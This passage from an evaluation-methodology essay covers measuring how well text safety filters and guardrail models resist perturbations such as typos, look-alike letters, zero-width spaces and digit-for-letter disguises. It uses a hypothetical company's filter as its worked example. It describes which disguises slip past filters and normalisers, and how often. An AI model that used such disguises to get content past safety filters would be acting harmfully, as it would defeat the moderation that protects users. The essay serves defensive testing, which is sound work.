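- Normalised text, all ten perturbations: (4 × 5 + 6 × 20) / 10 = 14%
- The six perturbations that the normaliser doesn't undo: 20%

The 36% miss rate makes the filter look worse than it is in Fernleaf's service, because two thirds of it comes from inputs that the filter never receives there. The 14% is correct for the whole pipeline, but it understates how often the filter misses altered text. In four of the ten tests the filter received unaltered text, so the average includes its 5% miss rate on clean text four times. In the other six tests, where the altered text reached the filter, it missed 20%.

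Both averages also depend on how many reversible changes the tester happens to include. If r is the share of perturbations that the normaliser undoes, the averages are

raw: 60r + 20(1 − r) = 20 + 40r

normalised: 5r + 20(1 − r) = 20 − 15r

With eight reversible perturbations out of ten, the same filter would score 52% raw and 8% normalised. A critic could raise the score by adding more kinds of invisible character and testing without the normaliser, while a vendor could lower it by adding the same characters and leaving the normaliser on. The average without reversible changes stays at 20% in both cases, although it depends on which irreversible changes the tester chose.

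The choice can also affect which filter a company buys. Suppose a rival filter also misses 5% of clean messages, but misses 30% under the four reversible perturbations and 28% under the other six.

| Average miss rate | Fernleaf's filter | Rival filter |
|---|---|---|
| All ten, raw text | 36% | 28.8% |
| All ten, behind Fernleaf's normaliser | 14% | 18.8% |
| The six that the normaliser doesn't undo | 20% | 28% |

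The rival filter does better on raw text because it handles odd characters better. The normaliser removes that advantage, which makes Fernleaf's filter the better choice. A company that has no normaliser and doesn't plan to install one should still prefer the rival, assuming its users send the ten kinds of change about equally often. If it can install one, it will do better with Fernleaf's filter and the normaliser than with either filter alone.

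Other scores have the same problem. Perturbations that the normaliser undoes can never flip a verdict, so including the four would reduce the average flip rate by 40%. They would also inflate the k in a worst-of-k miss rate. After normalisation, the ten altered versions of a message give the filter at most seven different inputs (the six surviving versions and the clean text), so reporting "worst of ten" would overstate the test's difficulty.

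### A rule for sorting the perturbations

The following rule applies to claims about a single service whose preprocessing the tester can inspect. It keeps every perturbation in the test but excludes some from the main score.

1. Run the deployed normaliser on the clean and altered versions of every text, both harmful and harmless. Leave out pairs that the perturbation didn't change.
2. If the two outputs match in every remaining pair for a perturbation, move it to a separate pass-or-fail check of the pipeline.
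3. If the outputs match in only some pairs, or in none, keep the perturbation in the main score, including the texts that the normaliser repaired.
4. Report the filter's results on raw and normalised text side by side for each perturbation.
5. Name every perturbation that isn't in the main score, along with the normaliser and its version.

The first two steps don't use the filter's verdicts, so the tester can finish them before running the filter. This order matters because a tester who has already seen a 60% miss rate has an obvious motive to call the perturbation reversible.

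Requiring a match in every pair is safer than allowing a few mismatches. If 95% of pairs were enough, the tester could exclude a perturbation even when the perturbed texts in the other 5% all got past the filter. Under the strict rule, a single mismatch keeps the perturbation in the main score, even if it comes from a minor gap such as the missing capital "I" in Shill and Nandi's table, which barely affected detection. This does little harm when the gap is that minor, because the perturbation's miss rate will be close to the clean one. The developer can also add the missing entry and repeat the check on new texts.

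In step 3, the tester has to keep the repaired texts as well. Suppose the normaliser repairs 70 of 100 messages in which digits replace letters. The filter misses 5% of those 70 and 40% of the other 30, so its overall miss rate is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%

This is the right figure for how often such messages get through Fernleaf's service. Among the 30 messages that the normaliser failed to repair, the rate is 40%. That rate doesn't show what happens to a typical user of this disguise, but it helps in deciding whether to improve the normaliser or the filter, so the tester can report it next to the main figure.

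Another reason to include partial repairs in the main score is that they may depend on the exact form of the test. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) found that a typo corrector and the encoding method from *Robust Encodings* protected classifiers only when the typos obeyed certain restrictions. A tester who used only such typos might see nearly all of them repaired and wrongly conclude that typos in general no longer mattered.

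The pass-or-fail check can be small. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a protective layer for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, has three test cases for evasion: a login credential with look-alike letters, personal data with its digits split up, and an encoded instruction. Each case has an expected outcome, and the system passed all three. The paper attributes the credential result to Unicode normalisation before the pattern check. Normalisation also worked on the split digits, but a second guard on the assistant's output fired too. If the normaliser had been broken, that guard might have hidden the fault in the final outcome. *PerceptFence* therefore also runs the cases with only the redaction step active, and they passed there too.

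Fernleaf's check should therefore compare the texts that reach the filter in the live service. Running the normaliser's code separately would show that the code works, but not that it runs before the filter. The check should also include texts that the normaliser must keep distinct, such as "10²" and "102". Otherwise a normaliser that deleted everything would pass. Fernleaf can repeat the check whenever it changes the normaliser, the filter or the order of the steps. A single failure should stop the release until someone finds the cause.

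Reporting raw and normalised results side by side helps readers with different pipelines. Fink and colleagues did much the same with their figures before and after the preprocessing check. The raw and normalised columns show how the filter performs when the normaliser fails and when it works, respectively. Clean text needs both columns too, because the normaliser may have raised the miss rate or false alarm rate on ordinary messages.

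With the numbers from the example, Fernleaf's report might read:

> Across six perturbations, Fernleaf's filter missed an average of 20% of harmful messages, compared with 5% when the same messages were clean. This average leaves out full-width letters, zero-width spaces, extra spaces between words and random capitals. Version 3.2 of Fernleaf's normaliser gave the same output for the clean and altered versions of all 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages under each of these four changes. Without the normaliser, the filter missed 60% of the harmful messages under each change. The normaliser did not change the miss rate on clean messages. False alarm rates for every perturbation, with and without the normaliser, are in the full results.

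The 60% figure for full-width letters is the relevant one for readers whose own service lacks a normaliser, while those considering Fernleaf's whole service can see that full-width letters are not the filter's main weakness.

### Where the rule fails

The rule doesn't work for comparing filters that have different pipelines, because it would give each one a different set of perturbations. If two companies used exactly the same filter but only one had a normaliser, then with the numbers above, the company with the normaliser would report 20% over six perturbations and the other would report 36% over ten. The 16-point gap would be meaningless because the two scores cover different perturbations. On the same ten perturbations, the companies would score 14% and 36%, and the normaliser would account for the whole 22-point gap. On the six that neither pipeline undoes, both would score 20%.

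A buyer choosing between two complete services should run all ten perturbations through both and compare the results for each perturbation. If the buyer is choosing a filter for an existing pipeline, they should put that pipeline in front of each candidate and apply the rule once, so that every candidate's main score covers the same perturbations.

A candidate filter may have a normaliser inside its tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues tested questions in six decorative Unicode styles, such as full-width letters and letters in circles. The model whose tokenizer applies NFKC lost an average of 9% of its accuracy, while four others lost between 58% and 62%. Excluding these styles because one model mostly undoes them would remove one of the largest differences between the five. The tester should exclude a perturbation from a comparison only if every candidate's preprocessing undoes it. The NFKC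 model's losses also ranged from 2% to 19% depending on the style. An exact reversal should have caused no loss, so the styles belong in even this model's main score.

Outside testers usually can't see how a hosted moderation service preprocesses text. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tested the robustness of four such services, including OpenAI's and Google's, and cautions that a newer version of OpenAI's model could change the results. If a service gives the clean and altered versions of each text exactly the same score across hundreds of texts, it probably normalises them, but the tester can't confirm this and the company could change it at any time. It is safer to test the service as a whole, date the test and report the results for every perturbation separately, so that readers can see which changes had no effect.

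A company that sells a filter for use in other people's systems doesn't know which normalisers its customers will run. It could publish raw results as the main figures and add results for one or two common normalisers that customers can install. Moving any perturbation to a pass-or-fail check would be misleading, because there is no deployed pipeline to check.

The rule also assumes that the filter reads only the normalised text. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends also inspecting the raw text and raising an alert if normalisation removes control or formatting characters. Shill and Nandi cite a detector that uses the difference between the raw and normalised text as evidence. In such a system, N(x′) = N(x) no longer guarantees the same verdict, so the tester has to run the filter and keep the perturbation in the main score. Harmless texts are especially important here because a filter that treats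 every invisible character as suspicious could flag a great deal of correctly written Persian.

A passed check covers only the changes that the tester tried. If the claim concerns a determined attacker, the tester can't leave out all look-alike letters just because the normaliser reversed the 30 on the list, since the attacker can look for one that the normaliser's table lacks. An adaptive test should allow any look-alike and run every attempt through the normaliser. Attempts that the normaliser undoes will fail unless the filter already misses the clean text, so the tester doesn't have to exclude them in advance.

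## Building the set of perturbations and defending the choice

The sorting rule can be applied only once the tester has a list of perturbations. Such a list is easy to write, but anyone who dislikes the results can say that it contains the wrong changes. The best defence is to write down a reason for every perturbation, strength and weight before running any filter.

### The model from image recognition

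Most corruption suites follow the pattern of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing image classifiers, and altered them with 15 programs. Three add noise, four add blur, four imitate weather or daylight, and four imitate digital effects such as heavy compression. Each program has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every photograph. They wanted a fixed set so that researchers couldn't change the criteria for success or pick the corruptions that suited their method.

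They also wanted the corruptions to be new to the classifier, so they ask researchers not to train on them, and to say so clearly if they do. They supply four extra corruptions, one from each category, for tuning.

The main score is the corruption error. Let E(s, c) be a classifier's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and B(s, c) the error rate of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the baseline. Then

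CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [B(1, c) + … + B(5, c)]

Dividing by the AlexNet baseline adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption, since fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A classifier can get a good mCE by being accurate on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich add a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rates in the formula. ResNet-50, a newer network, had a clean error rate of 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mCE was 76.7, but its relative mCE was 105.0. It made fewer mistakes on altered photographs because it made fewer mistakes in general, but the alterations raised its error rate slightly more than they raised AlexNet's. The same can happen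 with safety filters, so a low miss rate on altered text doesn't show that the alterations had little effect on the filter.

### What doesn't carry over to text

Text perturbations have no natural scale of strength. An image program can add slightly more noise to every pixel, and changing one pixel rarely matters. But Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020) point out in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* that changing a single word or character in a text can change its correct label. The number of edits is also a poor measure of strength because texts differ in length. Two of the film review datasets that Desai and colleagues used average 18 and 233 words per review, so changing one word alters 5.6% of an average review in the first and 0.4% in the second. Some changes, such as lowercasing, can't vary in strength because they are either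 applied or not.

Safety filters also have no standard baseline like AlexNet, and dividing by a baseline's error rates gives strange results when the baseline rarely errs. Suppose a baseline filter misses 2% of harmful texts under random capitals and 40% under typos, and a new filter misses 6% and 30%. The new filter has the lower average miss rate, 18% compared with 21%. But its ratios to the baseline are 3.0 and 0.75, which give a mean corruption error of 187.5, almost twice the baseline's. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. With an always-wrong baseline, the score is a plain average of error rates, which is the safer choice for filters. The tester also has to compute the score separately for misses and false alarms.

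Preprocessing matters far more for text than it did for the photographs Hendrycks and Dietterich tested. When they evened out the contrast of each photograph and trained ResNet-50 a little further on the results, its mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7 to 74.5. But a text normaliser can remove some perturbations completely.

### The reasons that existing text suites give

Desai and colleagues name ImageNet-C as a major inspiration. Their suite has five kinds of spelling error, six kinds of noise (such as stray spaces, emojis and homoglyphs) and synonyms. They justify it by saying that such variations occur naturally in text people write online, which is a fair reason to include typos. They also say that synonyms are almost guaranteed to preserve a text's meaning and class, but the human ratings that Morris and colleagues collected in the same year suggest otherwise.

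Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, took 23 text corruptions from three existing toolkits to test models that generate images from captions. They sort the corruptions into three levels by the unit of text changed. Eleven change characters, eight change words and four change whole sentences. The only strengths are "light" and "heavy". They argue that testing under common corruptions is essential for practical use, but they give no reason for choosing these 23 and seem to have used them because they were available in the toolkits.

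Their way of picking difficult captions would be a mistake in a safety test. They favoured captions whose heavily altered versions were least similar to the originals, according to a sentence encoder. With harmful texts, this would favour those whose altered versions were no longer harmful.

*PL-Guard* aims to imitate the noise in human writing, but it doesn't report how often people make each kind of error. It chooses the number of edits uniformly from one to twenty, so a text receives 10.5 on average. Fernleaf's messages contain one error in forty words. At that rate, a text would need 420 words to contain 10.5 errors, but the paper's examples are single sentences. The paper also illustrates the need for the test with a deliberate disguise, a digit replacing a letter in a telltale word, rather than an accidental error.

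The results still show that filters differ greatly in how much their scores drop on altered text. A small Polish classifier fell from a macro F1 of 0.927 on clean text to 0.913 on altered text, while GPT-4.1, prompted without examples to act as a filter, fell from 0.812 to 0.559. The filter with the best score on clean text fell from 0.938 to 0.814. But each filter's score on altered text combines all perturbation strengths, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-4.1 fails after two edits or only after fifteen.

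Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) describe Dynaboard, a platform that ranks language models on several qualities, including robustness. It measures robustness with TextFlint, a toolkit that alters each example so that the platform can check whether the model's answer changes. They started with typos and small rewordings and expected the measure to improve over time. They justify having a robustness score but say little about why it should start with these changes. This is less of a problem because developers submit the model itself and not just its answers. If the set of perturbations changes, the platform can run old models on the new set, so the change doesn't make earlier results useless.

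Functional tests give better reasons. Each one starts from an ability the model should have and checks it with examples made for the purpose. CheckList (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) works this way. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering abilities such as understanding negation and coping with typos, mostly one at a time. HateCheck applies the approach to hate speech. Ma and colleagues run hate speech models on HateCheck, although their ranking uses a different test set.

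Each functional test has a clear justification, because a failure shows that the model lacks a named ability. A tester can justify perturbations in the same way by writing each one as a sentence such as "The filter recognises an insult when the user repeats letters in it". If the sentence sounds pointless, the perturbation probably is. A functional test doesn't show how often the ability is needed, so the tester still has to get that from the claim about who sends the text.

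### Choosing families by mechanism

A long list of perturbations can look thorough and still give too much weight to one type. Of the 23 perturbations that Zhang and colleagues used, seven are kinds of misspelling (six character changes that replace, insert, swap or delete letters, and one word change), and only one uses homoglyphs. Because their score weights all 23 equally, misspelling counts seven times as much as homoglyphs.

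Near-duplicates can decide which filter wins. Suppose filter A misses 15% of harmful texts under any kind of misspelling and 45% under any kind of paraphrase, while filter B misses 25% under both. A suite with seven misspellings and three paraphrases gives

A: (7 × 15 + 3 × 45) / 10 = 24%

B: 25%

and A looks slightly better. If the tester first averages within each family and then across the two families, A scores 30% and B still scores 25%.

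The tester should therefore group perturbations by what they do to the filter's input. Four mechanisms cover most of the changes described so far:

- The letters look the same or nearly the same but have different codes, as with homoglyphs and full-width letters.
- The words break into unfamiliar tokens, as with typos and repeated letters.
- The boundaries between words move or disappear.
- Ordinary words replace other ordinary words, as with synonyms and paraphrases.

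These groups overlap, because a homoglyph also breaks a token. To check for redundancy, a tester can run two or three filters that aren't under test and see which texts they miss. If neighbouring-key typos and swapped letters cause misses on almost the same texts, the tester can drop one or have the two share a weight. Using other filters keeps the tester from dropping the perturbations that a particular product handles badly.

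Testers who take candidate perturbations from *perturber* will usually have to regroup them, because its families follow the structure of the toolkit's code and the formats it handles.

### Setting the severity

The simplest scale is the share of words altered, which can be compared between long and short texts. To imitate careless typists, a tester should take the shares from real messages. Desai and colleagues list typo rates of 1.8%, 2.8% and 2.9% for three collections of reviews, apparently as shares of words. These are close to the one word in forty in Fernleaf's claim. Their rate for encyclopaedia entries is 10.7%, probably because a spelling checker counts unusual names as mistakes. A tester who measures typos automatically should therefore check a sample by hand.

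At one error in forty words, about 60% of 20-word messages stay clean. The tester can save effort by testing only messages with at least one error, then combining the results. If the filter misses 10% of clean harmful messages and 16% of those with an error, the miss rate for this group of users is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 16% = 12.4%

provided that the two kinds of message are otherwise alike.

For disguises, the share of all words altered is a less useful measure, because people who disguise a message alter the words that might give it away. The natural settings are to alter the most important word, the three most important, or all the words that matter.

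Neither scale allows comparisons between families. Full-width letters can alter every word and leave the text readable, while replacing half the letters in a third of the words can make it incomprehensible. Desai and colleagues reprint a well-known passage in which most of the longer words have their inner letters scrambled, and most people can still read it.

To compare families of perturbations, the tester can measure severity by how hard the text is to read. People who haven't seen the clean version retype each altered text in normal spelling, and the severity is the share of words they get wrong. The tester then adjusts each family until readers get, say, 1% of the words wrong at its mild setting and 5% at its strong setting. This takes more work than counting edits, but it makes "mild" mean roughly the same thing for typos as for homoglyphs. It won't work for synonyms or paraphrases,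 which are easy to read at any strength. For those, the tester has to set the limit by the share of altered texts whose original label no longer applies.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) used a third method in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They adjusted new image corruptions until a classifier with ordinary training made about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C. This works well for comparing two suites, but it defines a perturbation's strength by how many errors one model makes. Full-width letters would count as severe if the filter failed to recognize them, even though people can read them.

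A perturbation's severity does not predict how much it will harm a filter's performance, however the tester sets that severity. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. It used 42 corruptions at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off, for 133 settings in all. On one set of questions, a blur that imitates frosted glass lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of 8.1 percentage points at its lowest setting, while darkening the picture at the highest setting lowered it by 1.6. Turning the picture upside down, which has no strength setting, did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at full strength.

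These comparisons between different corruptions show that "low" and "high" can't serve as a common scale, but they don't rule out that more blur does more harm than less. Similarly, in Altıntaş and colleagues' quizzes, full-width letters, which anyone can read, did far more harm than ordinary typos.

A tester who assumed mild corruptions were harmless and ran only strong ones would have missed the damage from mild frosted glass. For each of the nine models, between 64% and 90% of the mildest corruptions caused a loss of at most one point, and a few caused nearly all the damage. Saxena and colleagues therefore report the largest loss at the lowest severity as a separate score. This score also suits safety filters, because it is hard to excuse a filter for missing harmful text that anyone can read easily.

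### Fixing the random choices

Most perturbation programs randomly choose which words and letters to change. They derive these choices from a number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same altered text. Saxena and colleagues fix a seed for each picture so that every model gets the same test. In a text suite, this prevents one filter from getting a typo in "the" while another gets it in the word that matters.

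A single seed can still give an unusually high or low score by chance. Desai and colleagues averaged three runs whenever they placed changes at random. The tester should do at least this, choose the seeds in advance, and report how much the results vary between them. If two filters' scores differ by two points but scores vary by three points between seeds, the results don't show which filter is more robust.

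It also helps to build each severity level on the one before it. In ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, most sequences alter each picture a little further at every step. A text program can likewise keep the typos from the mild setting and add more for the strong one. Any extra misses then come from the added typos rather than from moving the existing ones.

Other conditions should also stay constant, especially the instructions that accompany the text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran five filters with seven templates for those instructions. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1.0 percentage point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A tester who used one template for the clean texts and another for the altered ones could easily mistake the effect of the template for an effect of typos.

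### Deciding on combinations

Real messages can contain several changes at once, such as a typo in one word and a digit in another. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten perturbations make 45 pairs, or 405 if each perturbation has three severities.

Arif and colleagues measured how much the combinations add. In one test, on a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, they altered 1,000 pairs of questions with synonyms, typos, contractions and changes of punctuation, each at six levels from no edits to five. They ran all 1,296 (6⁴) combinations of levels. They then discarded any combination if another did more damage without straying further from the original text, or stayed closer to the original without doing less damage. When they measured closeness by shared runs of characters, 13 combinations remained.

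| Changes used together | Settings tried | Settings kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Two | 150 | 7 | 4.7% |
| Three | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Four | 625 | 2 | 0.3% |

Arif and colleagues emphasise that the best settings include combinations of changes, and most of the 13 best settings do combine them. But single changes gave the most for the effort, and settings with three or four changes were rarely worth running. A second measure of closeness gave almost the same counts. Combinations of three did better on computer code and pictures, so the pattern isn't universal. Neither measure of closeness for text checks whether the label is still correct.

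A tester can reasonably run every perturbation alone, then a few pairs that the senders in the claim would plausibly produce. Pairs are particularly useful for testing a normaliser, which may repair combinations less well than single changes, as Baszta's did. The tester should state the order in which the programs run, because a program that looks up synonyms won't recognise a word that already contains a typo.

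### Keeping some families out of training

Developers often train models on altered examples to make them more robust. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes this as still a dominant approach in image research. The practice is sensible, but it makes results from a corruption suite harder to interpret. A filter may do well because it handles odd text in general, or because it was trained on the same alterations that the test uses.

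Leaving the exact test corruptions out of the training data doesn't solve this. Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures made by laying shifted copies of a photograph over one another, which happens to look like blur. The classifiers became much better at recognising pictures with motion blur, although none of the training pictures had been blurred. Training on pictures with changed colours, which don't look blurred, gave no such benefit.

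To find out how much of the progress on ImageNet-C came from such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like the original 15. They fixed their selection method before looking at how the training methods performed. The table shows the error rates of four of the classifiers they compared.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions |
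|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed equally well on the original suite. On the new corruptions, AugMix kept more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. Patch Gaussian adds patches of noise to the training pictures, so it mainly prepares a classifier for noise. For all seven training methods that Mintun and colleagues tested on these photographs, the error rose by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. Five networks that didn't depend on altered training pictures showed no consistent rise, so the new corruptions probably weren't just harder.

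A held-out family, one the developer has used for neither training nor tuning, must therefore differ in mechanism from the families the developer did use. If a filter was tuned on neighbouring-key typos, swapped letters would not count as a held-out family. Mintun and colleagues likewise consider ImageNet-C's four spare corruptions too similar to the other 15 to be a proper check.

Even a small amount of training on an alteration can be enough for a model to handle it well. In another of their experiments, the error on one kind of noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. The tester should therefore ask the developer for a complete list of alterations in the training data, including rare ones. The list should also cover any published test sets in that data, since 765 of the 900 altered texts in *PL-Guard* were in Baszta's training data.

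Young tested safety filters themselves, but with new prompts rather than new perturbations. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones, most of which present a harmful request as business or research. Every filter reported was less accurate on the new prompts, by up to 57.2 percentage points. But the two sets aren't directly comparable, because the public set appears to include about 500 harmless prompts, which most filters handled well, while 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts each filter caught.

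| Filter | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The last two columns are ranges because Young doesn't say how many of the ten harmless new prompts each filter got right. (The paper's counts for its sources add up to 100 more prompts than its stated total, but its accuracy figures fit 510 harmless and 935 harmful ones.)

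For the two filters that did best on public prompts, the drop is real and very large. For LlamaGuard-3-8B it disappears, because that filter missed nearly four fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. Young suggests that the stronger filters may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the new prompts could be a different kind of text. Young also wrote them with particular weaknesses in mind. Whatever the cause, the ranking on public prompts was a bad guide to the ranking on new ones, and only testing on prompts new to the filters could reveal this.

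If the whole suite is published, developers can train on every family of perturbations, leaving none held out for the test. One compromise is to publish the programs and altered texts for most families and keep one or two families private until the test is over. The private families become public after the results appear, so the next edition needs new ones.

### Weighting the families

Any average gives each perturbation family a weight, even if the tester never thinks about it. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. But their mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruptions equally, presumably because nobody knew the real frequencies.

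As with the share of disguised messages, the tester can calculate how much the unknown proportion matters. In the example with seven misspellings and three paraphrases, let p be the weight on misspellings, leaving 1 − p for paraphrases. Filter A scores 15p + 45(1 − p), or 45 − 30p, and filter B scores 25. A is better only if

45 − 30p < 25

that is, if misspellings have more than two thirds of the weight. A buyer who is confident that misspelt messages are more than twice as common as paraphrased ones can choose A. Everyone else should see both figures.

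On Ma and colleagues' platform, accuracy or a similar measure gets half the weight by default, and speed, memory, fairness and robustness share the other half. An even split would give robustness one eighth of the total. Readers can change these weights, so those who care more about robustness can raise its weight and see how the ranking changes.

If the tester has to publish one number, equal weight for each family is easier to defend than equal weight for each perturbation, because adding another kind of typo then can't shift the result much. The tester should also recompute the ranking with each family left out in turn, because a few perturbations can account for most of a method's advantage. On the ten new corruptions introduced by Mintun and colleagues, nearly all the benefit of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian came from two. Without those two, the methods had average errors of 57.3% and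 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

### A small suite, filled in

The table below lists ten perturbations for Fernleaf, all written down before the test. The normaliser completely undoes four of them, so under the sorting rule these go into a pass-or-fail check. The other six belong to four families, which have equal weight in the average. Fernleaf also reports every perturbation separately. Synonyms are the held-out family, and the developer has confirmed that the filter's training data contained no texts altered this way. The pair in the last row is not included in the average. The tester uses three seeds for each random change and applies every perturbation to both harmful and harmless messages.

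| Family | Reason for inclusion | Severity | Validity check | Does the pipeline undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors: missing, extra, neighbouring and swapped letters | Careless typists make them | One word in 40, as in Fernleaf's messages; one in 10 as a stress setting | Two annotators label 100 harmful and 100 harmless altered texts | No |
| Respelling: repeated letters; dropped letters | People disguise words this way on social media | The most important word; the three most important | As for typing errors, for each change | No |
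| Symbols: inserted special characters; digits for letters | People disguise words this way, and readers still understand them | The most important word; the three most important | As for typing errors, for each change | Digits in 70 of 100 texts; special characters in none |
| Encoding and layout: full-width letters; zero-width spaces; extra spaces between words; random capitals | Copied text can contain them, and a broken normaliser would let them reach the filter | Every letter in full width; the other three in one word in five | Annotators read 20 texts for each change on screen | Yes, in every pair tested, so pass-or-fail check only |
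| Synonyms (held out) | They show whether the filter depends on particular words, though the claim names no sender who uses them | One word in 10 | Two annotators label every altered text | No |
| Pair: typing errors with digits for letters | A careless typist may also disguise a word | One typo and one disguised word | As for typing errors | In a few texts, where the normaliser restores the digits and the typo is only an extra space |

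## Scoring the filter and reading the result

The tester sets the filter's threshold on clean text, runs the clean and altered versions of every harmful and harmless text at that threshold, and counts the errors. The results are easy to misread because one filter can have several correct miss rates, each for a different kind of sender.

### Setting the threshold once

A live service applies the same threshold to every message, because its operators can't know in advance which messages contain typos. A test should do the same. Suppose a filter gives ten texts the scores below, and typos lower each score by 0.25, to a minimum of zero.

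| | Clean | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 |
| Harmless | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.05, 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter makes no mistakes on the clean texts and misses two of the five harmful texts with typos. A tester who refitted the threshold for the misspelt texts, for example to 0.25, would report no errors. But if the service used 0.25 for all texts, it would flag two of the five clean harmless texts.

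Metrics that don't use a threshold don't reveal the same failure. A common example is AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC is 1, the maximum, in both columns because the typos lowered the scores but left every harmful text above every harmless one.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on probes, but they changed the language model under the probe rather than the text. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 cases, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Setting a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine cases from the first phase of the study. This repair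 is useful, but a test that reset the threshold before measuring would have missed the rise in false alarms.

Refitting the threshold can change the reported score a lot. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of their training, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. Using 0.5 throughout lowered F1 by 17 points on one dataset and by less than one point on two others. A table of scores at each dataset's best threshold would not show the 17-point loss.

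AUROC is still worth reporting alongside the fixed-threshold results because it helps show what kind of fix the filter needs. If the miss rate rises but AUROC stays about the same, a different threshold may be enough. If AUROC falls, the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap more, and moving the threshold mostly trades one kind of error for the other.

The clean text used to set a filter's threshold also matters. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three detectors of prompt injection (instructions smuggled into text that a language model reads). Each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of clean harmless prompts, then kept the same for every other dataset. Setting the thresholds first is right, but the clean set held only 399 harmless prompts, so each threshold depended on about four of them. On new prompts of the same kind, the false alarm rate could easily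 be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.5%. A tester should use a larger set to choose the threshold and a separate one to measure the false alarm rate.

The false alarm rate can be very different on harmless text from another source. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on curated prompts may not keep its false alarm rate on real users' messages. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small filter for Russian and English that flagged 4.3% of harmless replies in one of its makers' test sets and 56.3% in another, a set of role-play. Fernleaf should therefore set its threshold on a sample of its own clean messages.

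The filter's instructions also have to stay fixed, as Young's comparison of templates showed. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" changed one model's miss rate from 80% to 2% and its false alarm rate from 3% to 73% on the same texts.

### Counting errors on both kinds of text

Let s(x) be the score that the pipeline gives text x, t the fixed threshold, and p(x) the altered version of x. Then

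miss rate = (number of harmful texts with s(p(x)) < t) / (number of harmful texts)

false alarm rate = (number of harmless texts with s(p(x)) ≥ t) / (number of harmless texts)

flip rate = (number of texts whose verdict differs between x and p(x)) / (number of texts)

For a list of k perturbations,

worst-of-k miss rate = (number of harmful texts with s(p(x)) < t for at least one p on the list) / (number of harmful texts)

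The tester computes the miss and false alarm rates for clean text as well, and the flip rate separately for harmful and harmless texts.

The harmless texts should resemble the harmful ones in topic and length, and should receive the same perturbations at the same severity. If the harmful prompts concern drugs and the harmless ones concern gardening, a filter can score well just by recognising the topic. Oblakov and colleagues matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one from the same field, such as pharmacology for drugs. They altered 345 harmful and 450 harmless prompts in eight ways.

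Their results also show why the clean and altered figures must come from the same texts. The filter flagged 1.6% of all 4,234 clean harmless requests, but 5.3% of the 450 that the researchers later altered. After they put those 450 into lower case, it flagged 3.3%. Lower-casing therefore reduced false alarms on these texts, although a comparison with the 1.6% figure would suggest that it doubled them.

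### What a steady average can hide

Among n harmful texts, let b be the number that the filter catches when clean and misses when altered, and c the number that it misses when clean and catches when altered. Then

change in miss rate = (b − c) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n

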